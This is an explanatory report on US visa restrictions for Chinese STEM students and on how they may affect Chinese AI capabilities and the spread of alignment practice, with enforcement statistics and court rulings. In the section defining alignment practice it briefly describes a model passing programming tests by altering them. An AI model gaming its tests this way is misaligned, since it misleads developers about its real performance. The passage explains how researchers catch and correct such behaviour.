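# US visa restrictions on Chinese STEM students: effects on Chinese AI capabilities and on the spread of alignment methods

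## How do Chinese STEM students enter US AI research, and what could travel back with them?

American universities and AI companies draw heavily on researchers who took their first degree in China. The Paulson Institute, a think tank on US–China relations, found that 38% of the top AI researchers at US organisations in 2022 had graduated from Chinese universities, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. Many of them came to the United States for graduate study and stayed to work.

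Since 2020 the US government has made that route harder to follow. It has barred some Chinese graduate students because of their institutional ties, announced in 2025 that it would revoke the visas of many more, and required a $100,000 payment for some work visas. These measures could slow Chinese AI development by withholding training, or speed it up by keeping able people in China. They could also prevent Chinese developers from learning methods that make AI systems safer.

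### From a Chinese degree to an American job

A typical Chinese student entering US AI research finishes a bachelor's degree in computer science in China, then seeks a US doctorate in machine learning. Few of her classmates do the same. Stanford SCCEI's *How China’s College Boom Expanded Graduate Programs, Enrollment, and Employment for Americans* reports an estimate, based on Chinese college quotas and US visa records, that for every 100 additional college graduates in China, about 3.6 more graduate students came to the United States. Most of them entered master's programmes in STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics). Fewer entered doctoral programmes, which are the usual training for a research career.

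Once a US university admits a Chinese student, she applies at an American consulate for an F-1 visa, the visa for full-time students. By law, she must have a residence abroad and wish to come temporarily and solely to study, according to *Optional Practical Training Fees* (2026) from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which oversees foreign students after they arrive. A consular officer may therefore refuse her for seeming likely to stay. Yet about 84% of Chinese science and engineering doctorate recipients do stay in the United States, according to the National Science Board's *The State of U.S. Science and Engineering 2026* (2026). The United States rejected 36% of Chinese student visa applications in 2023, a record at the time, according to Migration Information Source's *Amid Declining U.S. Enrollment, Many Chinese Students Cite Negative Experiences*.

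Proclamation 10043, which President Trump signed in May 2020, acts at this first step. It bars Chinese graduate students and researchers tied to entities that support military-civil fusion, the Chinese state's policy of using civilian research and industry for military ends and military research and industry for civilian ends. It also covers J-1 exchange visitor visas, which many established researchers use to visit American laboratories. Open Doors (2026), an annual survey of international exchange, counted 25,983 Chinese scholars at US institutions in 2024/25, more than from any other country, though not all held J-1 visas.

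The doctorate will take our student five years or more, and she may stay in the US for as long as she keeps to the terms of her status. In July 2026, DHS issued a rule that would have admitted most F-1 and J-1 holders for at most four years and required them to apply for any extra time. A federal judge in Massachusetts struck the rule down on 16 November (Rahman, *Judge Strikes Down Trump's New Visa Limit on Foreign Students*, Newsweek). The 2025 revocation plan, which the administration soon scaled back, threatened students who were partway through their degrees. American computer science departments depend on students like her. Temporary visa holders of all nationalities earned 61% of US doctorates in computer and information sciences in 2024, according to the National Science Board.

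After graduating, she can work under Optional Practical Training (OPT), which lets F-1 students take jobs in their field for a limited time. A school official recommends her, and US Citizenship and Immigration Services issues the work permit. Any graduate can work for up to 12 months, and those with STEM degrees can work for a further 24, according to *DHS Proposes $70,000 Fee for Foreign Student Work Program* (2026). For an AI researcher, this is often the first full-time job in a company. About 67% of doctoral graduates on F-1 visas use OPT, according to *DHS's $100k Fee on STEM OPT Would Break High-Skilled Immigration* (2026) from the Institute for Progress, a think tank that opposes the fee. DHS proposed the fee in October 2026. A university would pay $70,000 for a student's first period of OPT and $30,000 for each later one, so the full three years would cost $100,000.

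To stay longer, she needs an employer to petition for an H-1B, a temporary visa for specialised workers that generally allows up to six years. Congress caps the yearly number for most employers, so she may not get one even if an employer petitions for her. If she is already in the country, she can move from F-1 to H-1B without leaving, which is called a change of status. Proclamation 10973, the September 2025 order, requires a $100,000 payment with certain new H-1B petitions, but two federal judges have blocked the fee, according to Xinhua's *U.S. gov't proposes 70,000-USD fees for int'l student work program* (2026).

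The last step is usually a green card, which gives her permanent residence, so she no longer needs these permissions. Until then she relies on temporary ones, which can add up to fourteen years: five of doctoral study, three of OPT and six on an H-1B.

She can also go home at any point. In a 2024 survey of 1,252 Chinese graduate students, mainly in STEM, about as many planned to return as to stay. Two-thirds of those who meant to return planned to apply for OPT first, and 24% of them hoped for an H-1B, Migration Information Source reports. A returnee, meaning a Chinese researcher who trained or worked abroad and went back, may therefore bring home only a degree, or also several years of experience at an American company. Yang Zhilin earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and then founded the Chinese AI company Moonshot AI. Yao Shunyu was a top researcher at OpenAI before he became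 chief AI scientist at Tencent, the Chinese internet company, KrASIA reports.

The effect of a restriction depends on which stage of the path it targets. A bar at the F-1 stage rules out both careers. A charge on OPT or the H-1B lets a student finish an American doctorate but makes it harder to get an American job afterward, which may send her home sooner.

### How many students are on the path

The number of Chinese students in the United States peaked at 372,532 in 2019/20, according to Open Doors' *Country and Area Facts and Figures 2025* (2026). The pandemic accounts for part of the fall that followed, but the decline went on after travel resumed. The newest count, in IIE's *U.S. Colleges and Universities Host 1.1M International Students* (2026), is 254,458, or 32% below the peak. (IIE, the Institute of International Education, publishes Open Doors.)

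| Chinese students in the US | 2023/24 | 2024/25 | 2025/26 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Undergraduate | 87,551 | 78,583 | 74,594 |
| Graduate | 122,778 | 120,229 | 114,043 |
| Non-degree | 5,517 | 5,126 | 4,276 |
| On OPT | 61,552 | 61,981 | 61,545 |
| Total | 277,398 | 265,919 | 254,458 |

Open Doors counts people on OPT as students, so only about 193,000 of the latest total were enrolled at a university. Undergraduates account for most of the decline. Their number has halved since its peak, while graduate numbers have fallen by 16.8%, according to Huxiu's *中国赴美留学少了一半，全球首次大降温，最新门户开放报告数据惊人* (2026), a Chinese-language analysis of the same release.

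Graduate students matter most for AI research, and more than half of Chinese graduate students in the US were in STEM in 2018/19, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET estimated that 40,000 Chinese master's students and 36,000 Chinese doctoral students made up 16% of all STEM graduate students at US universities. Widely cited government estimates had put that share at 25%. In autumn 2025 the National Science Board counted about 38,000 Chinese doctoral students in science and engineering. Its category also includes the social sciences, so the two doctoral figures do not establish growth, but they suggest that the number of Chinese doctoral students has not collapsed.

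According to Huxiu, 23.3% of Chinese students at all levels in the US in 2025/26 studied mathematics and computing, 18% engineering, and 10.8% the physical and life sciences, for a STEM total of about 52%. These are broad fields, and none of the counts covers AI separately.

### What a researcher carries

*Capabilities* are what an AI system can do, and the know-how for building systems that do more. Much of the daily work on capabilities is slow trial and error. For example, a researcher might raise the share of computer code in a model's training data, train a small version, and check whether it solves more programming problems.

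*Alignment practice* means the methods and working habits developers use to make a model behave as intended and to test whether it does. Suppose a model scores well on programming tests. A careful researcher reads its solutions before trusting the score, because a model can pass by altering the tests. If she finds that it did, she changes the training so that cheating earns no reward, then tests the model on new problems.

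*Tacit knowledge* is know-how that people learn by working with those who have it, and that is hard to get from documents alone. Suppose a model's error suddenly jumps halfway through a training run, and a newcomer wants to stop the run. Her colleague has watched many error curves and thinks this one will settle within the hour. A slightly different shape would have made him suspect corrupted data, but he might struggle to write down how he tells the two apart.

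Capabilities work and alignment practice both draw on written knowledge, which researchers can get without a visa, and tacit know-how, which they have to pick up in person. Researchers in Beijing and California read the same papers and often publish in the same places. KrASIA reports that Tsinghua University in Beijing was the top author affiliation for papers accepted in 2025 at NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences. Visa rules govern where people learn and work, so they mostly affect the spread of tacit know-how and who benefits from these researchers' labour.

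Someone who has worked on a modern language model usually knows both how to make it more capable and how to align it. After a model's basic training, developers often use people's ratings of its answers to make it more helpful and to teach it to refuse dangerous requests. The same team may do both in the same week with the same software. A consular officer therefore cannot admit an engineer to learn one skill but not the other.

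The proportions vary, though. A doctoral student in computer vision may never have tested a model for deception. Companies that build the largest models also have working practices that a university lab may lack, and the student would encounter these during an internship or OPT.

### Two separate questions

A developer's rivals have reason to want it to have good safety methods, because a badly behaved model can harm people far from its maker. For example, a Chinese model could help a stranger write malicious software that damages an American hospital. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, anyone can run a copy and the developer cannot recall it. Rivals also watch each other's release schedules, so a company that expects its competitor to test thoroughly has less reason to cut its own tests short. Two governments that wanted to agree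 on limits would also need testers on both sides who trusted the same methods.

A serious objection is that methods for making a model do what its developer intends also make it more useful to that developer, including for military work or censorship. People who think the main danger is the Chinese state's use of AI, rather than accidents, have less reason to welcome the spread of these methods.

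The trade-off depends on how much the restrictions slow Chinese capabilities and, separately, on how much they keep Chinese developers from learning alignment practice. If American training matters a great deal for capabilities but safety methods can easily be learned from papers, the restrictions slow a rival with little harm to safety. If Chinese developers can build strong systems without US-trained staff but learn careful testing mainly from such staff, the restrictions leave Chinese systems about as capable but less carefully tested.

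Visa restrictions could even increase Chinese AI capabilities, since a student who is refused a visa keeps working on AI. She may enrol at Tsinghua, or go to Britain or Canada, both of which had more Chinese students in 2023 than in 2019, according to Migration Information Source. The effect of refusing her is the difference between what she would have learned and built in the United States and what she learns and builds elsewhere.

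## Whom does Proclamation 10043 keep out?

Proclamation 10043 bars people for their ties to organisations that support military-civil fusion, but the US government has never published a list of those organisations. The rule seems to mainly affect graduates of about eleven Chinese universities. It probably stops a few thousand people a year, many of whom never apply for a visa.

### The text, clause by clause

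President Trump signed *Proclamation 10043* (White House, 2020) on 29 May 2020, and it took effect on 1 June. He found that China was running a large campaign to acquire sensitive American technology, partly to modernise the People's Liberation Army (PLA), and was using some students, mostly postgraduates and postdoctoral researchers, as "non-traditional collectors of intellectual property". He singled out those who had been associated with the PLA.

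He needed that finding to use section 212(f) of the Immigration and Nationality Act, which lets a president, without a vote in Congress, suspend the entry of any class of foreigners whose entry he finds detrimental to US interests. The Supreme Court upheld a much broader travel ban under the same section in 2018. The Court has repeatedly held that Congress's power over immigration is strongest in deciding whom to admit, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Visa Issuances, Refusals, and Revocations* (2026), and Congress has delegated much of that power to the executive.

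The suspension applies to Chinese nationals who seek F or J visas to study or do research, except undergraduates. It applies equally to one-year master's students and experienced postdoctoral researchers. It does not apply to H-1B visas, so a company could in principle hire someone whom the rule would bar from a university course.

Four kinds of tie to a covered organisation count: receiving its funding, working for it, studying there, and doing research there or on its behalf. Funding counts only while the person receives it, but the other three never expire, so a bachelor's degree from a covered university counts the same whether it was awarded in 2008 or last summer. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that favours more immigration, the State Department has also applied the rule to people who attended such universities before the rule existed.

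A covered organisation is one that "implements or supports" military-civil fusion. Trump defined neither verb, but he defined military-civil fusion as action by or for the Chinese state to acquire foreign technology and divert it to military use. Other parts of the US government use the term differently. *Assessing the Scope of U.S. Visa Restrictions on Chinese Students*, a study for CSET (Zwetsloot, Weinstein and Fedasiuk, 2021), points out that the Defense Department's definition is about merging China's own civilian and military industries and does not mention foreign technology. Read literally, the proclamation might not cover a university that designs missiles using only Chinese research, though nobody seems to apply it that way.

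The proclamation exempts permanent residents, spouses of citizens or permanent residents, and members of the US armed forces and their families. It also exempts people whom the United States must admit under international agreements, such as the United Nations headquarters agreement. Officials may make exceptions for people whose entry would help law enforcement or serve the national interest.

For students, the most important exemption covers fields that would not contribute to military-civil fusion. The Secretaries of State and Homeland Security decide which fields qualify but have not published a list. A historian from a covered university should be able to get a visa, but an AI researcher almost certainly cannot use this exemption. Consular officers screen applicants against a Technology Alert List of sensitive subjects, and the last version to become public, from 2002, already included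 artificial intelligence.

Section 6 required the Secretary of State to consider revoking the visas of students and researchers already in the country who met the same criteria. The State Department had revoked more than 1,000 visas by autumn 2020, according to *US Does Not Unfairly Target Chinese Students Entering the Country*, a fact-check by VOA, the US government's international broadcaster.

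A student whose visa is revoked can normally stay in the United States and finish her degree, because a visa is a travel document. To deport her, DHS would have to start separate removal proceedings, which a court could review. But if she leaves the country, she cannot return without a new visa, and the proclamation will be an obstacle to getting one.

### Applying a rule without a list

Consular officers apply the proclamation to one applicant at a time. Suppose a graduate of Beihang University, an aerospace university in Beijing, has a place on a machine-learning doctorate in Illinois. The officer looks at where she has studied and worked and what she plans to research, then decides whether any of those institutions supports military-civil fusion and whether her field could contribute to it. The proclamation leaves the standards to the Secretary of State's "sole discretion". She cannot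 check beforehand whether her university counts, and if the officer refuses her, she has no published criterion to argue against.

Applicants therefore have to guess. Some Chinese media speculated that the rule covered five more universities, which had failed to satisfy US export-control checks. It is also unclear whether the rule covers scholarships from the China Scholarship Council, which pays for many Chinese students to go abroad. The proclamation does not name the council, but the Vanderbilt Hustler's *Vanderbilt PhD candidate joins lawsuit against restrictive immigration law* (2022) lists it among the barred ties. Zwetsloot and colleagues thought officers might count it as one.

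The Hustler, a student newspaper, reported that Liu Zheng, a doctoral candidate at Vanderbilt University in Tennessee, could not re-enrol for the following semester because of the proclamation. Vanderbilt had already judged Zheng worth training and had begun the training.

*Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, reported two other cases. It said that border officers stopped a National Cancer Institute researcher in November 2023 and a Yale doctoral student the next month, and that both were then deported. The officers told the researcher that the State Department had cancelled the visa. VOA inferred that Proclamation 10043 was the likely reason in both cases.

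Zheng was among thousands of Chinese nationals at American universities who volunteered to help with a lawsuit against the rule. No court appears to have blocked or narrowed it since. The challengers were unlikely to win, because judges seldom second-guess visa refusals and the Supreme Court has read section 212(f) broadly.

### How many people should it stop?

The best estimate is still the one Zwetsloot and colleagues made for CSET in early 2021, before much enforcement data existed. They first had to guess how officials would interpret the two undefined terms.

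For the organisations, they chose eleven civilian universities on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign bodies that face strict export controls. Seven of these are the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group that includes Beihang and the Harbin Institute of Technology. China's industry ministry supervises the seven, which have long supplied engineers to the arms industry. The other four are Sichuan University, Tianjin University, Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, and the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China. They assumed that all STEM fields would count, because Chinese plans for military-civil fusion list technologies as varied as quantum devices, new materials and environmental protection.

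They then used two datasets. The first came from the reports Chinese universities publish on what their graduates do next. In 2019 the eleven universities produced 86,109 graduates at all levels, of whom 8,779 went abroad to study, about 2,847 of them to the United States. Four of the universities did not report how many went to the United States, so the researchers assumed it was 32% of those who went abroad, the average for the other seven.

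The second dataset was the Survey of Earned Doctorates, a US government survey that reaches over 90% of new PhDs. Of the 5,624 Chinese citizens in the 2017 survey who had a first degree from China, 546 had earned it at one of the eleven universities. Allowing for growth in enrolment, the researchers estimated that about 820 new doctoral students a year came from these universities. This implied that roughly three-quarters of the people affected were prospective master's students.

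The figure of 2,847 leaves out people who worked for a few years before applying, and graduates of other universities whom the rule might bar because of an employer or a scholarship. Huawei, the telecoms company that the US government links to military-civil fusion, is the most common employer of graduates from China's best universities. To allow for both groups, Zwetsloot and colleagues raised their estimate to between 3,000 and 5,000 a year, but said they had low confidence in it.

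Unnamed officials had given *The New York Times* and Reuters the same range in 2020. The match is only limited support for the CSET range, because only the bottom of that range rests on data. The researchers had no count of the extra people included in the higher figure, and they knew of the press range.

The result depends heavily on which universities officials include:

| Universities covered | Graduates going straight to US study, 2019 | Share of Chinese PhD graduates in the US, 2017 |
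| --- | --- | --- |
| Eleven on the Entity List | 2,847 | 10% |
| Five that failed to satisfy export-control checks | 874 | 4% |
| Ten that produce the most US doctorates | not estimated | 41% |

The groups do not overlap. The last group includes Peking University and Tsinghua, and earlier research had found laboratories with military links at universities in this group. If officials counted these ten as well as the original eleven, the rule would bar about half of incoming Chinese doctoral students.

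Zwetsloot and colleagues compared the number of people affected with the number of Chinese students who start a STEM graduate degree in the US each year, which they estimated at 18,732 for autumn 2019. On that basis, the rule would block between 16% and 27% of these new students. US officials preferred a figure of about 1%, which compared the number affected with all 370,000 or so Chinese students then in the country. Most of those students were undergraduates, were in non-STEM fields, or had arrived in earlier years.

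None of this covers visiting researchers on J-1 visas. US universities had about 48,000 Chinese scholars in 2018/19, but no public source recorded where they had worked before. This gap matters because China specialists and university officials told CSET that researchers pose a greater risk of technology transfer than students.

### How many has it stopped?

The State Department publishes a yearly table of visa refusals by legal ground, which for two years had a separate line for Proclamation 10043. *Immigrant and Nonimmigrant Visa Ineligibilities* for fiscal 2020 shows 107 refusals under the proclamation, but the rule was only four months old when that fiscal year ended, and the pandemic had closed most consulates. The number rose to 1,964 in fiscal 2021.

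The department stopped publishing a separate count for Proclamation 10043 from fiscal 2022. Since then it has published only a total for all proclamations under section 212(f), covering applicants of every nationality.

| Fiscal year | What the line counts | Refusals | Refusals overcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | Proclamation 10043, from June | 107 | 3 |
| 2021 | Proclamation 10043 | 1,964 | 47 |
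| 2022 | All section 212(f) proclamations | 1,764 | 123 |
| 2023 | All section 212(f) proclamations | 1,209 | 75 |
| 2024 | All section 212(f) proclamations | 1,102 | 48 |

The figures are for temporary visas. A refusal is "overcome" when the applicant shows that the ground does not apply or gets a waiver. Some refusals overcome in one year were issued the year before, so the last column does not give an exact success rate, but it suggests that few refused applicants overcome the refusal.

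Refusals under Proclamation 10043 probably moved into the general line, which counted only 206 refusals in fiscal 2020. If so, that line's later totals are upper limits on refusals under the proclamation. Cato's estimate of about 1,600 such refusals in 2022 fits within the State Department's total of 1,764 for that year. The upper limit for fiscal 2024 is 1,102, a little over half the 2021 figure.

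The 1,964 refusals equal about 10% of the 18,732 new STEM graduate students. This share is rough, because the denominator is a pre-pandemic estimate and some of the people refused were probably visiting researchers or students returning to a course. It is still a better guide to the rule's effect on the supply of researchers than the figure of about 2% that VOA cites in arguing that the policy is narrow. That figure compares the refusals with the 90,301 F-1 and 3,048 J-1 visas that the United States issued to Chinese nationals in fiscal 2021, and most of those visa holders could not have been affected.

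Both shares leave out people who never apply. A student who hears that consulates are refusing graduates of her university may not spend months on American applications, and if she doesn't apply, she won't appear in the State Department's table. Zwetsloot and colleagues counted such people as blocked and thought they might be the majority of those blocked. If the CSET range is right, roughly 1,000 to 3,000 people were deterred from applying in 2021, in addition to the 1,964 whom officers refused.

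Officers may also have let many covered applicants through, which could explain the gap between 1,964 refusals and an estimate of 3,000 to 5,000. The rule would then be weaker than the refusals suggest, whereas it would be stronger if the gap exists because students were deterred from applying. Neither the refusal counts nor their fall after 2021 can show which explanation is right, since refusals would decline over time under either a well-known bar or a loosely enforced one.

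### From Trump to Biden and back

The proclamation stays in force until a president terminates it, and President Biden never did. The dispute is over how seriously his administration enforced it.

*From Ph.D. to PLA*, a September 2025 report by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, accuses the Biden administration of failing to enforce the rule. The committee asked six American universities where their Chinese students had studied before, and found graduates of the Seven Sons among the current graduate students. Beihang graduates were at all six universities.

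That is some evidence of leniency, but it does not prove the charge. Some of these students may have arrived before June 2020 and still been finishing their doctorates. Others may hold green cards or study exempt subjects. Biden was in office for more than eight months of fiscal 2021, including the summer, when most students apply, so his administration probably made a large part of the 1,964 refusals. That is evidence against the strongest version of the claim, but the later totals are consistent with a milder version, in which enforcement slackened.

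The second Trump administration has kept the proclamation alongside its wider 2025 plan to revoke visas. The Select Committee wants Congress to write the proclamation into law so that a later president could not simply end it.

### Does a former university pick out the AI researchers who matter?

The rule, as officials seem to apply it, misses most of them. Graduates of Tsinghua and Peking University, the two universities at the centre of Chinese AI research, can still get visas. Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI and Yao Shunyu of Tencent both took their first degrees at Tsinghua, so the narrow version of the rule would not have stopped them. Only about a tenth of Chinese doctoral graduates in the United States came from the eleven universities, and most of the people the rule affects want a master's degree rather than a doctorate.

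The proclamation does keep out some people who work on AI. Several of the eleven universities are strong in computing, and 313 graduates of Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications alone went to the United States in 2019. But the test does not distinguish a Harbin graduate who worked on missile guidance from a classmate who worked on machine translation. The Seven Sons are also prestigious, and nobody knows how many students consider defence work when they choose one at eighteen.

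Critics have called the rule too vague and badly aimed. Elsa Kania, a specialist on military-civil fusion, described its account of that policy as "fairly vague and rather questionable". Anja Manuel and Kathleen Hicks argued in *Foreign Affairs* that a narrow version of the rule made perfect sense, but that a broad one could shut out thousands of people with no link to the PLA and push talent towards China. Other researchers worried that the rule would miss defence programmes at universities that are not on any list.

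The proclamation's vagueness has a reasonable security justification. If the State Department published its list, the Chinese government could route people through universities that were not on it. Before 2020 the department had told Congress that it lacked the authority to refuse some applicants it considered risky, and a loosely worded rule gave officers more discretion. Zwetsloot and colleagues accept this point but add that vagueness also makes the policy harder for Congress and the public to check.

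The Select Committee also rejects the argument that research meant for open publication is harmless to share. It argues that much of the value of working in an American laboratory comes from what is never published, such as raw data, failed experiments and early knowledge of where a field is going. This argument about tacit knowledge is a good one, but it applies just as well to a Tsinghua graduate, so it does little to justify a rule that sorts people by university.

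Espionage cases do not justify excluding people by their old university either. Ji Chaoqun, who came on a student visa to study electrical engineering, was sentenced to eight years in prison in 2023. The Justice Department said he had gathered personal data on Chinese-American scientists and engineers for China's Ministry of State Security, which wanted to recruit them. His case shows that a spy can use a student visa, but showing that a person's old university predicts spying would require comparing graduates of covered and uncovered universities. No such comparison seems to be public.

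The committee proposes widening the rule to cover people it now misses. Visas would be refused to anyone affiliated with the 58 universities that China's defence-science agency helps to run, which include Tsinghua, Peking and Shanghai Jiao Tong, or with companies such as Baidu and Tencent. That would reach many of the strongest AI researchers, but it would also bar many more students. Six of the ten universities whose alumni earn the most US doctorates are among the 58, and their alumni made up 1,491 of the 5,624 Chinese PhD graduates in the 2017 survey. Adding those six to the original eleven would raise the share barred to 36%, before counting the rest of the 58.

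## What came of the 2025 plan to revoke Chinese students' visas?

The plan seems to have led to few revocations, if any. Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced it in May 2025, and within weeks President Trump was welcoming Chinese students again. Far fewer Chinese students got visas that summer, but much of the drop probably came from measures that applied to every country. A later rule that would have made long degrees harder to finish never took effect.

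### From revocation to welcome

On 27 May 2025 Rubio ordered a halt to visa interviews for students from all countries. The next day he announced that the State Department and DHS would "aggressively revoke" Chinese students' visas. He singled out students in "critical fields" and those with "connections" to the Chinese Communist Party. He also promised closer scrutiny of all future visa applications from China and Hong Kong.

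Rubio did not define "connections" to the Chinese Communist Party or "critical fields." The party has about 100 million members, so "connections" could mean a student's own membership or a relative's. His spokesperson, Tammy Bruce, declined to give examples of critical fields, according to *US to ‘Aggressively Revoke’ Visas Held by Chinese Students* (Ambrose, 2025). AI would presumably have been one. It was also unclear whether the plan was limited to these two groups. A senior official said that it applied to all students from China, according to Axios' *U.S. to begin revoking visas for Chinese students*, but Rubio's own statements left the question open.

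The same official noted that the announcement coincided with trade negotiations and said, "Everything is connected." On 11 June, after talks in London, Trump posted that the United States would keep its side of a deal with China, which included letting Chinese students use American universities. The threat may have been partly a bargaining chip, though the evidence for that is one unnamed official's remark and the timing.

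By late August, Trump was talking of admitting 600,000 Chinese students, and some of his supporters objected. He replied in an interview with the *Daily Caller* that a ban would be "insulting" and that the students helped smaller American universities, according to *Трамп настаивает на выдаче 600 тысяч виз китайским студентам* (2025), a Russian-language report from hronika.info.

Trump was in effect promising to leave things as they were, even though the number far exceeded the roughly 266,000 Chinese students in the United States in 2024/25. A White House official explained at the time that it meant two years' worth of visas under existing policy. That explanation only makes sense if it counts students rather than visas issued. Consulates issue well under 100,000 student visas a year to Chinese nationals, but adding the Chinese students present in 2023/24 to those present in 2024/25 gives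 about 543,000.

He had apparently not withdrawn the promise by July 2026, when he accused China of meddling in American elections. A Fox News opinion piece, *If China targeted our elections, why reward it with 600,000 student visas?* (2026), urged him to withdraw it.

### Did anyone lose a visa?

No public count of revocations under the plan seems to exist. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project catalogues US immigration measures, and its entry *DOS announces visa revocations for Chinese students* lists the plan as a directive in effect from 28 May 2025 but gives no number of revocations and no later action. The State Department can revoke a visa at any time at its discretion, so officials could have revoked a few people's visas under the plan without making it public.

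The nearest figure covers students of all nationalities. More than 6,000 foreign students had lost legal status by August 2025, according to UNC Media Hub's *Cut off from opportunity*, which cites a Reuters report. Reuters' source, a State Department official, attributed most of these cases to overstays and crimes. Some of the students were surely Chinese, but that does not show that they lost their status because of Rubio's plan.

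In 2020 the State Department announced more than 1,000 revocations under Proclamation 10043 within about four months. It has announced no such figure for the 2025 plan, which suggests a much smaller number. A large campaign would also have led to lawsuits and complaints from universities. Enrolment figures can't show how many visas were revoked, because a student who loses her visa can usually stay and finish her degree.

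### The fixed-stay rule

DHS took a slower route, through formal regulation. An F-1 student's entry record normally has no end date and is marked "D/S", for "duration of status". In August 2025, DHS proposed replacing this with fixed end dates. It published the final rule on 17 July 2026, to take effect on 15 September. DHS argued that the old system let people stay "indefinitely without routine government oversight" (Quaggin, 2026, *US to toughen up visa regulations for Chinese journalists, foreign students*).

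The student provisions applied to every nationality, and to J-1 visitors as well. Border officers would have admitted people until the end of their programme or for four years, whichever was shorter, plus 30 days. Many news reports described this as a four-year limit on studying in the United States. It was in fact a limit on each admission, as NAFSA's *DHS Final Rule on Duration of Status Will Go Into Effect* (2026) explains, and students could ask for more time. (NAFSA is an association of international educators, and it sued to stop the rule.)

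A Chinese student who had arrived on 20 August 2027 for a six-year doctorate in machine learning would have had university paperwork running to the summer of 2033, but permission to stay only until 19 September 2031. She would have had two ways to stay for the remaining two years.

If her university recommended an extension, she could apply for one to US Citizenship and Immigration Services, the agency that issues OPT work permits. She would have to file a form, pay a fee, give her fingerprints and perhaps attend an interview. The *FAQ* from UT Southwestern, a Texas medical university, advised applying at least 180 days early, which for her would mean March 2031. If she applied on time, she could usually keep studying for up to 240 days past her end date while waiting for a decision. A refusal could force her to leave without the degree.

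Or she could leave the country and ask border officers for a new admission when she returned, which would require a valid visa. If hers had expired, she would have to apply for another at a consulate, under whatever policy towards China was then in force. Going home while an extension application was pending could also cancel it.

A student would have needed more extensions to work after her degree, probably one for each of the two stages of Optional Practical Training (OPT). Even if she followed every rule, she might have faced three separate decisions on whether she could stay. University officials now handle most of this process, although the government already decides on her work permit.

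The limits on changing studies or universities might have mattered as much for AI. The rule barred graduate students from changing their field or level of study partway through a programme. A doctoral student in physics who became interested in neural networks could not have moved to computer science. If her supervisor took a job at another university, she would have needed special permission to follow. A student who finished one American master's degree could not have started a second in another subject.

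None of this happened. NAFSA, other university groups and several unions sued on 18 August 2026. Judge F. Dennis Saylor postponed the rule on 14 September, the day before it was due to take effect, and struck it down entirely on 16 November. *Judge Rules Against Department of Homeland Security Four-Year Visa Cap* (Connolly and Rose, 2026) quotes his finding that DHS had not explained how a discretionary review after four years would help it catch fraud. According to *Federal Court Rules in Favor of Coalition* (2026), a statement by the Presidents' Alliance, one of the plaintiffs, he also held that DHS should have properly considered improving SEVIS, the database universities already use to report on their foreign students. He ruled that DHS had exceeded its powers in setting the limits on changing course.

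The government can still appeal. It normally has 60 days, which would run to mid-January 2027, and two days after the judgment it was not known whether it would appeal, according to The Dispute Index's *DHS duration of status rule vacated* (2026). The old system stays in place unless a higher court intervenes, as NAFSA (2026) notes in its timeline of the case.

### How Beijing responded

The Chinese government objected to both measures. In May 2025 its embassy in Washington lodged a formal protest and told the United States to "immediately correct its mistakes", Axios reports. After DHS announced the fixed-stay rule, the foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian called it discriminatory and said China reserved the right to take countermeasures, according to *China hints at retaliation after US tightens student and journalist visa rules* (Chen, 2026). Lin also said the rule targeted certain countries,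 which fairly describes its stricter limits on Chinese journalists but not its terms for students.

State media went further. A *Global Times* editorial, reprinted in People's Daily Online's *Will fewer Chinese students make the US 'safer'?* (2026), accused Americans of using national security as a pretext for discrimination. Chinese officials did not say in these statements that the restrictions helped them by keeping talent at home. That is only weak evidence of what they believe, since a government would probably protest such treatment of its citizens even if it saw a benefit.

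### What happened to visa numbers

The most widely reported figure comes from the Center for Immigration Studies (CIS), a think tank that wants less immigration. It found that Chinese applicants received 46% fewer F-1 visas in May to August 2025, when most new students get theirs, than the summer average for 2017–19 and 2021–24. The College Fix's *Indian, Chinese student visas cut in half under Trump* (2026) quotes the CIS text that gives this baseline, but the Washington Examiner's *Dramatic decline in visas issued to Chinese and Indian students under Trump* (2026) reported the figure as a fall since 2017.

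| F-1 visas issued, May–August | China | India |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average of 2017–19 and 2021–24 | 73,853 | 55,717 |
| 2024 | 61,075 | 58,694 |
| 2025 | 40,034 | 22,149 |
| Change in 2025 from the average | −46% | −60% |
| Change in 2025 from 2024 | −34% | −62% |

Comparing 2025 with 2017 alone would attribute eight years of changes, including the pandemic and Proclamation 10043, to the second Trump administration. The seven-summer average has the same problem to a lesser degree, and it also includes 2021, when consulates were probably still serving people who could not get visas in 2020. By the summer of 2024, before Trump returned to office, the number of visas for Chinese students was already 17% below the average, which accounts for more than a third of the gap CIS found. The 34% fall from 2024 is a better measure of what changed in 2025.

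The decline was smaller over the whole of 2025 than in the summer. Consulates issued 28% fewer student visas to Chinese nationals than in 2024, and 23% fewer to all nationalities, according to an Inside Higher Ed analysis of State Department figures cited in *International enrollment in American higher ed declined in 2025* (Alexander, 2026).

Another published figure, 86,647 Chinese students in August 2025, counts arrivals, including students returning from holidays on visas they already had. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, described it as visas issued, but Chinese students received fewer than half that many visas in the whole summer. Bloomberg Law's *US Student Visa Arrivals Fall to Four-Year Low, Led by Asia Drop* (2025) describes the data correctly and reports that student arrivals from all countries fell by 19% that month.

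Enrolment fell much less than visas did. The Open Doors count of Chinese students dropped by about 4% between 2024/25 and 2025/26, and the count of graduate students by about 5%. Most students enrolled in any year arrived in earlier years, so one summer of low visa numbers has a limited effect on the total. If visa numbers stay low, a larger fall in enrolment will follow.

### Threat, rules or uncertainty?

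The fixed-stay rule cannot explain the 2025 drop in new student visas, because DHS did not propose it until the end of that summer. Revocations cannot explain the drop either, because cancelling a current student's visa does not reduce the number of new visas issued.

The best-supported explanation is that consulates processed fewer applications and refused a larger share of them. Rubio halted interviews for about three weeks in late May and June, close to the busiest time of year, and officers then had to check applicants' social media accounts. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that federal job cuts had also left fewer staff to handle visas. The worldwide refusal rate for student visas reached its highest level in a decade, according to Caixin's *U.S. Student Visas for Chinese and Indian Nationals Plummet Under Trump* (2026). These measures affected applicants of all nationalities.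 Consistent with that, NAFSA reports that the total number of F-1 visas issued in May to August fell by 36%, about the same as the fall for China. The drop for India was far steeper, though Rubio had made no comparable threat against Indian students.

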